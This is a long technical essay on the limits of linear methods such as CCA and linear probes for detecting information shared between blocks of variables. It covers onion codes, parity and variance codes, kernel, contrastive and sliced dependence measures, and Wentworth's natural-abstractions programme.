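At size 64, the standard comparison of linear and MLP probes would have suggested that the network stored hardly any of the sequence. The only probes that succeeded recovered one symbol at a time and used each to find the next. One was an ordinary recurrent network, which reached 98% even though it wasn't designed for onion codes.

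Csordás and colleagues confirmed the explanation by editing the state to replace one symbol with another and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. At size 64, swapping linear subspaces for single symbols never worked, and swapping subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked 1% of the time. Adding the difference between two symbols' directions at the right scale worked 87% of the time. The code depended on the form of the task as well as the size of the state. Networks of the same size that didn't receive their own output as input learned a code from which a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences.

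An onion code breaks the strong hypothesis, but covariance still detects it. In the three-bit version, h has a correlation of 0.37 with b₂ and 0.15 with b₃. In the networks, changing a symbol changes the vector added to the state, so the mean of the state depends on the symbol in each position. The linear probe fails because the larger layers obscure the smaller ones. Onion codes therefore show how much a linear method can understate the stored information, even though it still detects some.

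Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, since these models track far more features than they have activations, but the researchers did not test this. An onion code also suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order.

### Probes of language models

Direct comparisons in language models have mostly favoured linear storage. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear and two-layer MLP probes on labels for mathematical misconceptions and concepts, using *macro-F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally. On 565 examples labelled by misconception, the MLP probe did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons and never led by more than 0.012, though the larger probe may have overfit so few examples. On 15,384 examples labelled by concept, the MLP probe scored higher in all 12 comparisons, but by only 0.007 to 0.032.

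*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared linear probes with quadratic (degree-two) probes at telling singular from plural in three small Pythia language models. The linear probes were at least as accurate. A full quadratic probe has a weight for every square and every product of two activations, so it has about 132,000 weights for 512 activations. At that size it took 44 minutes to train, and it required too much computation for the two larger models. For the 5,120 activations of a model like Qwen-14B, it would have more than 13 million weights.

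These results concern labels that linear probes already predict well. A small gain from a nonlinear probe shows that the linear probe misses little information about such a label. It doesn't rule out other latents with no linear trace, and researchers who choose labels because a linear probe works on them will not find them.

### Circles and stored XORs

Some features need more than one direction but still shift the mean. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

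On an ideal circle, day k sits at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Each day has its own mean activation, so the cross-covariance matrix between the activations and seven day indicators has rank two. A linear probe can score each day by how closely an activation aligns with that day's mean. The correct day scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so the probe is always correct. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether the model moves continuously around the circle between days, by placing all seven days after the same text and comparing the resulting activations. The means differ whether the days form a ring or seven separate spokes, so the covariance is nonzero in both cases.

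A linear probe can, however, miss a coarser label on the same circle. On an ideal circle of 12 months, the odd-numbered and even-numbered months are each evenly spaced, so both groups average to the centre. A linear probe given only the position on the circle can identify any month but cannot separate odd-numbered months from even-numbered ones. Separating them takes a polynomial of at least degree six.

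For simple combinations, language models often store the XOR of two features as a direction of its own, which lets linear methods read a parity code. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe can tell almost perfectly whether a sentence has exactly one of two properties: beginning with "Alice:" rather than "Bob:", and containing the word "not". Shuffling the model's weights removes the XOR direction but leaves the two separate features readable, so the direction is a product of training. It is also weaker than the directions for the features themselves. The model has no obvious use for this combination, and why the direction exists is unclear. It may be a by-product of many computations that each depend slightly on both features. A model can't store every combination this way, since 100 features have about 10³⁰ possible XORs.

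### Are embeddings close to Gaussian?

If activations were jointly Gaussian, zero covariance would imply independence, so none of these exceptions would arise. In *The Universal Normal Embedding*, Tasker, Betser and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this for images. An *encoder* such as CLIP or DINO turns an image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and Tasker and colleagues report that the individual numbers behave like Gaussian variables. Diffusion models generate images from Gaussian noise, and running one backwards converts an image into the noise that would produce it. Tasker and colleagues hypothesise that the embedding and the noise are both noisy linear views of one approximately Gaussian latent space.

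Linear probes on either one could predict attributes of faces, such as smiling, and the two sets of predictions agreed. Moving the noise along the probes' directions changed the attributes in the generated image. This is good evidence that these attributes have linear traces in both places.

It is much weaker evidence that there is nothing else. Bell-shaped histograms for each variable don't make two blocks jointly Gaussian, as A = Z and B = sZ showed. Having many variables in a block doesn't help much either. Suppose two rooms of 100 coins each share a parity, and the coins in each room are replaced with 100 weighted sums, using a rotation that mixes all the coins about equally. Each sum adds up many small independent terms, so its histogram is close to a bell curve. The covariances between the rooms are still zero, and rotating back recovers the shared bit exactly.

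Relying on covariance would be justified only if the hypothesis held for the joint distribution of both blocks. The earlier result on correlated Gaussians would then apply too, so the embedding and the noise would have no exact natural latent unless one of their canonical correlations was 1.

### Two blocks of activations

All the probe and erasure experiments above compare activations with a label chosen in advance. A search for natural latents uses no label and compares two blocks of activations, such as the same layer at two distant positions in a text, or two layers at the same position. The relevant quantity is how much dependence remains between the blocks after subtracting from each its best linear prediction from the other, and probe accuracies don't measure it.

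Two layers at the same position almost certainly have some nonlinear dependence, because the network computes the later layer from the earlier one. Suppose an activation A follows a standard normal distribution, and a later activation is B = A + A² − 1. The best linear prediction of B is A, and the remainder, A² − 1, is uncorrelated with A but completely determined by it. The remainder is a nonlinear function of something a linear method has already found, so it isn't a hidden latent. A measurement of hidden latents would need to separate such functions from latents that have no linear trace in at least one of the blocks.

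Activations at distant positions in a text are better for this search, because less of their dependence comes directly from the network's own arithmetic. For two blocks of 5,120 activations, comparing every squared activation in one block with every squared activation in the other takes about 26 million correlations, which is feasible. Including the products of all pairs of activations within each block raises the number to about 170 trillion.

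## Methods that detect dependence beyond covariance

CCA returns zero on every code described so far, but running it on transformed variables, or replacing correlation with a broader measure of dependence, recovers many of them. How much each method recovers is easiest to see on four fixed test cases, all with zero covariance between the blocks:

- a two-bit parity, with two coins per block;
- a ten-bit parity, hidden among 100 fair bits in each block;
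- the earlier sign code, whose two 100-bit patterns agree in half their positions, with noise flipping 30% of the bits;
- the earlier variance code, with 100 variables per block and a variance of 1 or 4.

### Squares and products

The simplest extension of CCA applies it to the squares and pairwise products of the variables. This gives a correlation of 1 on the two-bit parity but still gives zero on the ten-bit parity. On the variance code it gives 0.93, because the best quadratic feature is the block's total energy. In the sign code, 2,500 products in each block depend on the latent, each pairing a position where the patterns agree with one where they disagree. Any such product in one block has a correlation of magnitude 0.026 with any in the other, but if all 2,500 are suitably summed within each block, the two sums have a correlation of 0.82.

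The number of features grows quickly with their degree. A block of 1,000 variables has 1,000 squares and 499,500 products, for a total of 500,500 quadratic features. Two such blocks have 2.5 × 10¹¹ cross-products, and storing their covariances takes about two terabytes. The running time of CCA grows with the cube of the number of features, so using quadratic features instead of the original variables multiplies it by more than 100 million. At degree three, each block has 167 million features, and two blocks have 2.8 × 10¹⁶ cross-products.

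The quadratic version of CCA also needs more than a million observations to give meaningful results, because CCA finds a perfect correlation between unrelated blocks when their combined features outnumber the observations. With ten million observations, unrelated blocks still produce sample correlations of up to about 0.44.

Testing the cross-products one at a time requires far less data. With 10,000 observations, the largest of 2.5 × 10¹¹ chance correlations is about 0.07, or seven standard errors from zero. Single squares in the variance code, with a correlation of 0.12, would stand out, but products in the sign code would not because the signal is divided among too many of them.

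### Kernels and distances

A *kernel* κ(x,x′) measures how similar two observations are, and it can replace a very long list of features. For example, the squared dot product (x·x′)² equals the sum of (xᵢxⱼ)(x′ᵢx′ⱼ) over all i and j, so it compares two observations on every quadratic feature xᵢxⱼ without listing any of them.

The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) uses one kernel per block. Let K hold the similarities between all pairs of observations of A, and L the similarities between the same observations of B, both shifted so that their rows and columns average zero. Then

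HSIC = (1/N²) Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

The value is large when observations that resemble each other in A also resemble each other in B. With the quadratic kernel, it equals the sum of the squared covariances between all products in A and all products in B. The number of similarities to compute grows with the square of the number of observations, so 10,000 observations require 100 million similarities per block, regardless of the number of products.

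To judge the result, we repeatedly shuffle how observations of A and B are paired and recompute HSIC. With the quadratic kernel, HSIC is three standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled values after about 25 observations on the sign code and about 130 on the variance code.

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which covers every degree:

κ(x,x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²)

The *bandwidth* σ sets how close two observations must be to count as similar. For blocks of n bits scored ±1, this kernel expands exactly into the products χ_S, and a product of k bits gets the weight

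w_k = qᵏ(1−q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where q = (1 − e^(−2/σ²))/2

Each weight w_S is the probability of picking exactly the set S of bits if each bit is included independently with probability q, which is always below one half. HSIC is the sum of w_S w_T c(S,T)² over all pairs of non-empty sets. Every weight is positive, so HSIC is zero only if every cross-coefficient is zero, which means that the blocks are independent. The Gaussian kernel is therefore formally sensitive to every dependence.

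But the weights of long products are tiny. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between observations. For two coins, the product then gets a weight of 0.04, and HSIC detects the parity after about 150 observations. For a block of exactly ten bits, the ten-bit product gets a weight of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The weight is so small because the kernel is smooth and treats two strings that differ in one bit as nearly the same observation, although their parities are opposite.

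A narrower bandwidth helps if the block contains only the ten bits. As σ approaches zero, all 1,024 products get equal weight, the kernel becomes a one-hot code, and a few thousand observations are enough. With ten relevant bits among 100, even the best bandwidth requires more than 10¹⁴ observations, because the kernel also spreads its weight over all the other products of about ten bits.

Bandwidth also matters for low degrees. With the bandwidth σ set to the median distance between observations, the Gaussian kernel gives most of its weight to single bits, which carry no signal in the sign code, so it needs about 9,000 observations to detect the dependence. With σ at about a third of that distance, it needs about 140. On the variance code, the median setting needs only about 20, because distances between observations depend directly on their energies.

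*Distance correlation* avoids the choice of bandwidth by comparing plain distances. With A′ and A″ as further independent observations of A, and B′ and B″ as their partners, the distance covariance is

E[|A−A′||B−B′|] + E|A−A′| E|B−B′| − 2E[|A−A′||B−B″|]

Dividing by the corresponding quantities for each block alone and taking the square root gives the distance correlation, a number between 0 and 1 that is zero only under independence. It amounts to HSIC with negative distance as the kernel, so it takes as much computation and has the same weakness. The distance correlation is 0.28 for the two rooms of two coins and 0.0009 for two rooms of ten coins, although both pairs share a bit perfectly. A distance correlation near zero is therefore poor evidence that the dependence is weak.

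Kernel CCA searches for the best pair of functions instead of adding up all covariances. It maximises

Cov(f(A), g(B)) / √[(Var f(A) + λ‖f‖²)(Var g(B) + λ‖g‖²)]

The norm ‖f‖ is large for functions that vary sharply, and λ sets the penalty on them. A product of bits with weight w has a squared norm of 1/w. For the ten-bit product above, this is about 2 × 10¹³, so the penalty removes that product.

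The penalty is still necessary. As Karakasis and Saad explain, a Gaussian kernel can produce any list of values on distinct observations, so without a penalty every kernel canonical correlation equals 1, whether or not the blocks are related. Even with a penalty, as the bandwidth shrinks, the correlation tends to a constant that depends only on the penalty. They conclude that a reported correlation is informative only when compared with the value that the same settings give for unrelated blocks. The full computation takes time proportional to N³, though approximations that keep m main directions reduce this to m²N.

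### Trained features

Deep CCA, introduced in 2013, replaces the kernel with a neural network for each block and trains both networks to make their outputs correlate. The choice of kernel therefore no longer fixes in advance how smooth the features must be, and a trained network can be applied to new data without comparing them with every training observation.

Karakasis and Saad also describe solutions in which the two networks' outputs match on the training data without reflecting anything the blocks share. In the simplest case, both networks output √(N/2) for one training observation, −√(N/2) for another, and zero for the rest of the N observations. Each network's output then has mean zero and variance one, and the correlation between the two outputs is 1. Sufficiently flexible networks can do this even for unrelated blocks, so only a correlation on held-out observations counts as evidence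 of dependence.

*Contrastive learning* trains networks f and g to pick out true pairs from false ones. For each observation it minimises the loss

−log [ e^(s(Aᵢ,Bᵢ)/τ) / average over j of e^(s(Aᵢ,Bⱼ)/τ) ]

together with the same expression with the blocks exchanged. Here s measures the similarity of f(A) and g(B), and τ is a scale called the temperature. If the blocks share one bit, a perfect model can rule out half of the candidates for B, which makes the ratio 2 and each half of the loss −1 bit.

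In *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) studied the solutions that minimise the loss. If f and g can be any functions, and some pair of them captures all the shared information while agreeing exactly, then every such solution captures that information and has the same number of dimensions as the shared latent. In one of their simulations, two blocks of 20 variables had two variables in common. The networks had three outputs each, but the learned features ended up with two dimensions.

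Their theorem describes the minimum of the contrastive loss but doesn't show that training reaches it. Training should reach it for the two-bit parity, the sign code and the variance code. For the ten-bit parity, the limits on gradient methods also apply to the contrastive loss, because its gradient is an average over observations.

### Slices

Another way to avoid the difficulty of high dimensions is to look at one direction at a time. *Sliced Mutual Information* (2021) defines sliced mutual information as the mutual information between a weighted sum of A and a weighted sum of B, averaged over random weight vectors of length one. It never exceeds the full mutual information and is zero only when A and B are independent. Each term in the average involves only two numbers, so it is easy to estimate.

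The sliced average can be tiny even when the blocks are strongly dependent. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) works out the case of d pairs of Gaussian variables, where every pair has the same correlation. As that correlation approaches 1, the mutual information goes to infinity, but the sliced version stays below 3/(d−1) nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), or about 0.03 nats for 100 pairs. It stays this low because a random direction in A almost never lines up with an independently chosen direction in B. In the paper's experiments with non-Gaussian variables, the level at which sliced mutual information stopped rising also fell as 1/d.

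They also found that copying one variable over all the others in a block raises the measure, even though this destroys information.

Like a smooth kernel, slicing is formally sensitive to parity but can fail to detect it in practice. Almost every weighted sum of two coins takes a different value for each of their four states, so a slice keeps the whole shared bit. The same holds for 100 coins, but the 2¹⁰⁰ possible values lie too close together to tell apart with any sample.

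*Max-sliced mutual information* takes the maximum over pairs of directions instead of the average. Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2023), in *Max-Sliced Mutual Information*, proved that it too is zero only when the blocks are independent, and that for Gaussian blocks the maximizing directions are those of CCA. Their estimator trains the directions and a neural network together. For one-dimensional slices, they bound its error by a constant times 1/√ℓ + 1/√N, where ℓ is the number of neurons.

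This improves results greatly for the sign code, where a random slice carries about 0.0001 bits and a slice along one of the patterns carries more than 0.7. For the ten-bit parity, the sum of the ten relevant bits is an excellent slice, because it gives the number of tails and therefore whether that number is odd or even. The error bound accounts for the amount of data but not for the search for that direction, which is the unknown-parity problem again.

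### A pretrained estimator

Neural estimators of mutual information often rest on an inequality that holds for any score function T:

I(A;B) ≥ E[T(A,B)] − log E[e^(T(A,B′))]

B′ comes from a shuffled pairing, and the best T makes the two sides equal. The usual approach trains a new network as T for each data set. *InfoAtlas* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one large model once on synthetic data sets. Given a new data set, the model produces the weights of a suitable T in a single pass.

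On eight benchmark cases with known answers and 5,000 observations each, InfoAtlas took 0.09 seconds, while fully trained networks took 26 to 68 seconds. Two of these cases amount to variance codes, since their true values match those of Student t distributions whose blocks are uncorrelated and share only a scale. For these two, the true values were 0.18 and 0.45 nats. InfoAtlas estimated 0.21 and 0.41, and a standard nearest-neighbour method estimated 0.07 and 0.25.

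The model accepts up to 20 variables per block, and Hu and colleagues found it unreliable below about 400 observations. Its synthetic training data are mixtures of up to 60 clusters, reshaped by random transformations. Two blocks of two bits with a shared parity and a little noise form a mixture of eight clusters, well within this range, but two blocks of ten bits would need 524,288 clusters.

For larger blocks, InfoAtlas averages over random slices, usually of five dimensions. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which slicing hides the shared information. Two vectors in the plane have the same length R but independent random angles. If R is either 1 or 1.01, measuring either vector's length gives R exactly, but in a one-dimensional slice the random angle causes much more variation than the difference in R. Using more slices makes the average less noisy but doesn't recover the information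 lost in each slice.

How fast the signal fades with dimension depends on how much the shared length R varies. Suppose A and B are each a vector of d standard Gaussian variables, and they are dependent only because they have the same Euclidean length R. If we take a one-dimensional slice of each, the squares of the two slices have a correlation of exactly 1/d, and the mutual information between the slices falls as about 1/(2d²) nats. At d = 100, the slices share only 0.00007 bits, although A and B share infinitely many. The correlation is then 0.01, and detecting it at three standard errors requires 90,000 observations. Five-dimensional slices raise the correlation between squared lengths to 5/d.

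In the variance code, the latent doubles the typical length of a block at every block size, so the sliced value stays at about 0.018 bits per one-dimensional slice as the blocks grow, while the information they share approaches one bit. Choosing the best slice doesn't help in either example, because all directions are alike.

### The methods compared

In the table, "obs." is the approximate number of observations needed for a statistic to rise three standard deviations above its shuffled values. The entries for kernel CCA, trained networks and InfoAtlas are expectations based on the arguments above, not test results.

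| Method | Two-bit parity | Ten-bit parity among 100 bits | Sign code | Variance code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CCA on squares and products | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| HSIC, quadratic kernel | 10 obs. | never | 25 obs. | 130 obs. |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel at median distance | 150 obs. | over 10¹⁴ obs. at any bandwidth | 9,000 obs. | 20 obs. |
| Distance correlation | 50 obs. | over 10²⁸ obs. | 9,000 obs. | 20 obs. |
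| Kernel CCA with a penalty | found | missed | found | found |
| Deep CCA, contrastive learning | found | missed | found | found |
| Sliced mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit in theory, none in practice | 0.0001 bits | 0.018 bits |
| Max-sliced mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit, if the search could find it | over 0.7 bits | 0.018 bits |
| InfoAtlas | found | missed | weak, through slices | understated, through slices |

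No method in the table detects the ten-bit parity, and neither would a more sophisticated statistic that relied on averages. In the other columns, the results differ mostly according to whether a method's features match the code. For example, the quadratic kernel needs a few hundred times fewer observations than distance correlation to detect the sign code, but several times more to detect the variance code.

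### Can learned features make linear methods sufficient?

One option is to train an encoder first and then apply linear methods to its output. A theorem about LeJEPA, a method for training such encoders, gives conditions under which this works. The encoder sees pairs of related views, such as two nearby frames of a video. Training pulls their embeddings together while keeping the overall distribution of embeddings Gaussian.

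Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume that each view is an unknown nonlinear function of some latents, and that the latents change between views by

z′ = ρz + √(1−ρ²) × noise

They proved that if the latents are independent Gaussians, the best encoder outputs the latents themselves, up to a rotation. For Gaussian pairs, the correlation between features shrinks with their degree, so any nonlinear distortion makes the two embeddings agree less. They also proved the converse, that only Gaussian latents have this guarantee among worlds with independent latents, a distribution that stays the same from view to view, and noise added to each latent.

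In simulations with up to 1,024 Gaussian latents, linear readouts of the embedding explained more than 99.9% of the latents' variance. For images of a simulated two-jointed arm, they explained 95% when the researchers drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, but at most 50% when the angles came from an arm pursuing goals.

A shared bit is not Gaussian, so the guarantee doesn't cover the codes in the table. It also doesn't cover perfectly shared latents. At ρ = 1, every function of the latents, linear or not, has the same value across views, so training doesn't favor the linear ones. Klindt and colleagues' bound on the recovery error contains the factor 1/(ρ(1−ρ)), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. This growth may matter only when ρ is very close to 1, since recovery in the arm experiment with Gaussian angles was as good at ρ = 0.99 as at any lower value.

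Painsky and Tishby (2018), in *Gaussian Lower Bound for the Information Bottleneck Limit*, asked more generally how much of the dependence between two blocks any transformation can turn into covariance. They looked for a function of A and a function of B that are each normally distributed and correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation can't exceed the maximal correlation, which is the target of nonlinear CCA, and giving the functions more dimensions doesn't raise the limit.

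The shortfall can be large. Suppose two blocks share one fair bit and otherwise contain private noise. If each block is mapped to a Gaussian variable, the correlation is highest when the shared bit sets each variable's sign and the private noise sets its magnitude. That correlation is 2/π, or 0.64, although the maximal correlation is 1. The Gaussian formula for mutual information then gives 0.37 bits instead of one. A linear method can therefore miss most of a discrete latent when the embeddings look Gaussian.

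### A search procedure

These results suggest an order of work for two blocks of real data, from cheap to expensive.

1. Set aside half of the observations, then remove the linear part. Run CCA on the other half and drop, within each block, the directions that correlate with the other block. Subtracting from each block its linear prediction from the other is a trap: two variables with a correlation of 0.5 leave residuals with a correlation of −0.5. Dropping directions can also discard part of a nonlinear code, so it is worth running the later steps on the full blocks as well, bearing in mind that these still contain the latents CCA has found.

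2. Test what remains against shuffled pairings. Compute HSIC with a quadratic kernel and with Gaussian kernels at several bandwidths, and take the highest standardised score. Do the same for each of 999 shuffles, so that trying many kernels doesn't inflate the result. If neighbouring observations resemble each other, as in a time series or in patches from one photograph, shuffle whole stretches or whole photographs. Otherwise ordinary similarity between neighbours can look like a link between the blocks.

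3. Try energies and products. The logarithm of each block's average square takes one number per block and catches most variance codes. Then correlate individual squares and products, as far as the number of variables allows. Unlike a kernel test, this identifies the variables involved.

4. Train a nonlinear model, such as deep CCA or a contrastive network, and score it only on the held-out half. Train it again on shuffled pairings to see what score the same settings produce when there is nothing to find.

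5. Plant codes of each kind, as in the earlier example with image patches, and rerun everything. A negative result should state the weakest planted code of each kind that the procedure caught, and the longest parity.

The last step often changes the interpretation of a negative result. With 10,000 observations, HSIC using a Gaussian kernel with its width set to the median distance would barely detect the sign code in which noise flips 30% of the bits. If noise flipped 35%, the same test would need about 58,000 observations, even though an observer who knew the two patterns could still identify the correct one from a single block about 95% of the time.

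## What a linear summary of distant information can certify

If any variable in one block has a nonzero covariance with any variable in another, the blocks share information, whatever their distribution. Hidden codes don't weaken that conclusion, but linear methods are unreliable for stronger ones, such as how much information the blocks share or whether a summary is complete.

### What each result proves

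For two variables with values ±1 and covariance r, *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* (2013) gives the least information they can share:

I ≥ 1 − h((1+r)/2)

Here h(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A covariance of 0.8 guarantees at least 0.53 bits of shared information, the same amount that a fair bit shares with a copy that is flipped one time in ten.

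For other variables, *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (2010) points out that correlation alone doesn't guarantee any particular amount of shared information. Suppose two sensors both read zero except once in a thousand observations, when both jump to the same random value of +1 or −1. Their correlation is 1, but they share only 0.012 bits. A useful guarantee also requires information about the variables' individual distributions. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) shows that if one variable is Gaussian, the Gaussian formula gives a valid minimum whatever the distribution of the other. A correlation of 0.5 then guarantees at least 0.21 bits.

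| Result, for the true covariances | What follows for any distribution | What follows if the blocks are jointly Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| One singular value above zero | The blocks share some information | The canonical correlations give the exact amount |
| r singular values above zero | A linear summary needs at least r weighted sums | r weighted sums are a complete summary |
| A canonical correlation of 1 | Each block alone determines a shared quantity | The same |
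| All singular values zero | Linear prediction does no better than the mean | The blocks are independent |
| A summary accounts for all the covariance | Nothing linear remains | The summary mediates |

The count r is a lower bound on the size of a *linear* summary, and a nonlinear one can be smaller. Suppose each block contains noisy readings of cos Λ, sin Λ, cos 2Λ and sin 2Λ, where Λ is a random angle. The cross-covariance matrix C has rank four, but all of the dependence between the blocks comes from the single number Λ. If the latent variable takes finitely many values, it must take at least r + 1.

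No covariance matrix can certify mediation without a further assumption. Suppose each room gets a third coin, which always matches the third coin in the other room and is independent of everything else. C now has one singular value above zero, and the summary it yields is the third coin. This summary mediates if the original pairs are unrelated, but leaves one bit of shared information unexplained if they follow the parity rule. Every covariance is the same either way, so no calculation on covariances can distinguish the two cases.

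Redundancy is easier to certify because a canonical correlation of 1 identifies a weighted sum that can be computed from either block alone. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any latent that mediates between the blocks must also determine this sum. A linear method can therefore find part of the shared latent, but it may miss the rest.

### Does small noise make the world linear?

Wentworth's original defence of linear methods was that a smooth system with small noise stays close to one state, where every curve looks straight. Near a typical value λ₀ of the latent, the conditional mean of a variable in A is then approximately

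E[Aᵢ|Λ] ≈ m + k(Λ − λ₀)

If a variable in A has slope k and a variable in B has slope l, the covariance of the two variables is about kl times the variance of Λ.

This defence even covers some products. Let two variables fluctuate independently around the same mean m, with standard deviation s. Writing the fluctuations as e₁ and e₂, the product is

(m + e₁)(m + e₂) = m² + m(e₁ + e₂) + e₁e₂

The linear term accounts for 2m²/(2m² + s²) of the product's variance, where m is the mean of each factor and s is its standard deviation. This share is 95% when m = 3s and 67% when m = s. For fair coins scored ±1, the mean is zero, so the linear term accounts for none of the variance.

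Symmetry can make the slope zero at a system's resting point. A pendulum rises by the same amount for equal swings to the left and right, so its height depends on the square of its sideways displacement. If left and right swings are equally likely, displacement and height have zero covariance, however small the swings. Two instruments recording the height would correlate, but a model linearised around the resting position would predict no correlation.

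A linear method can also miss a latent that controls the noise, even when the noise is small. Wentworth's example of a solid object in a warm bath shows this if the temperature can vary. If the forces between atoms were perfectly elastic, heating would make the atoms jiggle more without moving their average positions, so two distant pieces would share the temperature without any covariance between their positions. Real solids expand when heated because these forces are slightly lopsided. A metre of steel grows by about 0.012 millimetres per kelvin. This gives a linear method some trace of the temperature, but linearising the forces removes the term that causes the expansion.

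The defence also fails for systems that range widely. A gear's angle was one of Wentworth's first examples of a compact summary. Suppose a 20-tooth gear meshes with a 40-tooth gear, and we sample their positions at random moments as they turn. When the large gear is at angle θ, the small one is at −2θ. Apart from thermal jostling, each atom's coordinates are weighted sums of the cosine and sine of its gear's angle. Over a full turn of the large gear, the product of either cos θ or sin θ with either cos 2θ or sin 2θ averages zero. No atom in one gear therefore correlates with any atom in the other, even though the large gear's angle exactly determines the small gear's angle. If the gears only rocked by a degree or so around one position, all the atoms would move almost in proportion, and a linear method would find the link.

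### How the linear programme ended

By September 2021 Wentworth had given up on linear approximations, for a different reason. He had hoped to extend his method to chaotic systems by linearising them in small regions, measuring how fast nearby trajectories separate, and working out from that which information chaos destroys. But a chaotic trajectory travels far and then returns close to where it started, and the behaviour inside a small region doesn't show that it will return. Wentworth concluded that local linear approximations can't show whether a system is chaotic, let alone which information it destroys.

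Two systems can have the same linear approximation near every point but differ in how much information they preserve about the start. For example, if a number doubles at every step and can grow freely, its later values preserve everything an observer knew about its starting value. If the number is instead a position on a circle of length 1, doubling is still multiplication by two near any point, but whole turns are discarded. After ten steps, the first ten binary digits of the starting position are lost, and an observer who knew only those digits can no longer predict anything.

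Covariances measured over the whole circle would have revealed this loss. For a random starting point, recorded as a number between 0 and 1, the correlation between the first position and the current one halves at every step, falling to about 0.001 after ten steps. For the gears and the coins, however, the covariances are zero even when calculated exactly over every state the system visits. The gears also aren't chaotic. Wentworth's objection therefore concerns what one can calculate from local information, whereas a linear method misses the hidden codes even with perfect global information.

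Wentworth went back to theory, and months later this work led to the Telephone Theorem, whose conserved quantities can be any functions of the blocks. He argued that finding such functions only requires solving equations, which is far easier than summing over every possible setting of the noise. That is true in many cases, but the search can still be infeasible, as it is for a noisy parity.

In *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the programme, Erik, Leon and Lawrence objected that the theorem describes only the limit of infinite distance. A gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. They also pointed out that no theorem showed that the summaries were low-dimensional, and Wentworth conceded that he had overstated this. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell later spent three to four months trying to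 apply the theory by editing natural latents inside an image generator. It didn't work very well, and they learned little from the failure.

### Gaussian theorems as a guide

A 2026 series of forum posts, which includes *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, returns to Gaussian variables with a more modest aim. Theorems about abstraction in general are hard even to state, because most of the quantities have no formula. For Gaussian blocks, all of these quantities can be computed from the canonical correlations. The series acknowledges that the world is not even approximately jointly Gaussian, and leaves open how much we can learn from the results about the general case.

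The series describes the best approximate latent for blocks with many canonical correlations, in addition to the error floors for a single correlated pair. This latent lowers every strong correlation to a common level, the "waterline", and leaves weaker ones unchanged. With correlations of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3 and a waterline of 0.5, it reduces the first two to 0.5 and leaves the third at 0.3, so 0.48 bits of dependence remain unexplained. Since correlations fall with distance, the series predicts that shared concepts lose whole components one at a time instead of gradually blurring.

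Assuming joint Gaussianity excludes every code in which dependence starts above degree one. A test of the prediction that used only CCA could track the linear components as they disappear and still miss a shared variance. The Gaussian formulas can still fail when correlations between nonlinear features replace the canonical correlations. The two rooms have one pair of features with a correlation of 1, for which the Gaussian formula gives infinite information instead of one bit.

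Some of the series' results don't depend on the Gaussian assumption. The identity that links mediation and redundancy errors holds for any distribution. The half-bit redundancy error appears both for two long runs of a die of unknown bias and for blocks that share a continuous scale. The exact trade-off curves and the waterline have no proof for general distributions.

### Linear tools on learned features

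Another view is that raw data can hide information from covariance, but a trained network will represent that information in a form covariance can detect, so applying a linear method to the network's activations would be enough. Wentworth and Lorell cite successful attempts to merge separately trained networks, or graft parts of one onto another, as evidence that networks largely converge on the same representations. Erik and colleagues found the evidence more mixed. Separate training runs of BERT generalised differently, for example, and networks trained on the same algebraic task learned different representations.

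*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that, for any one input, a language model's computation can be rewritten as an almost exactly equivalent matrix. A few directions dominated the matrix's SVD, and many of them corresponded to recognisable concepts. But the matrix has to be recomputed for every input. A network that multiplies two coins is also linear in this sense, because with the second coin held fixed, the output is the first coin times a weight equal to the second. Across inputs that weight is +1 as often as −1, so its average is zero. Golden's result is therefore compatible with a parity code that covariance across inputs can't detect.

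The theorem of Klindt and colleagues concerns many inputs, but it guarantees linear recovery only for Gaussian latents. They argue that Gaussian latents are common, because the latents that matter for a task usually combine many small variables, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. The gas with two temperatures is a counterexample, because the average energy of a block combines many molecules but clusters around two values.

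One of their own test cases shows that canonical correlations can miss shared information even when each embedding is Gaussian. It rotates a Gaussian point A in the plane about the origin by an angle proportional to A's squared distance from the origin. The rotated point, B, has exactly the same Gaussian distribution as A. A and B determine each other, but both canonical correlations are only 0.025.

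The best argument for linear probes is that they recover most of the labels researchers have tried, so they may be enough for someone who wants to work with the concepts a network already uses. The argument is weaker for someone who wants to know whether a list of concepts is complete.

### Low-degree tools

If only stable functions carry information between distant blocks, one could search for low-degree functions and ignore high-degree ones. For Gaussian latents, correlation does shrink as the degree rises. The gas also fits this view, because chaos wipes out information about almost everything except its energy. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) adds that after a short time even a superintelligence could use nothing more to predict the gas's motion. But energy is a sum of squared velocities, so even this standard example requires quadratic methods.

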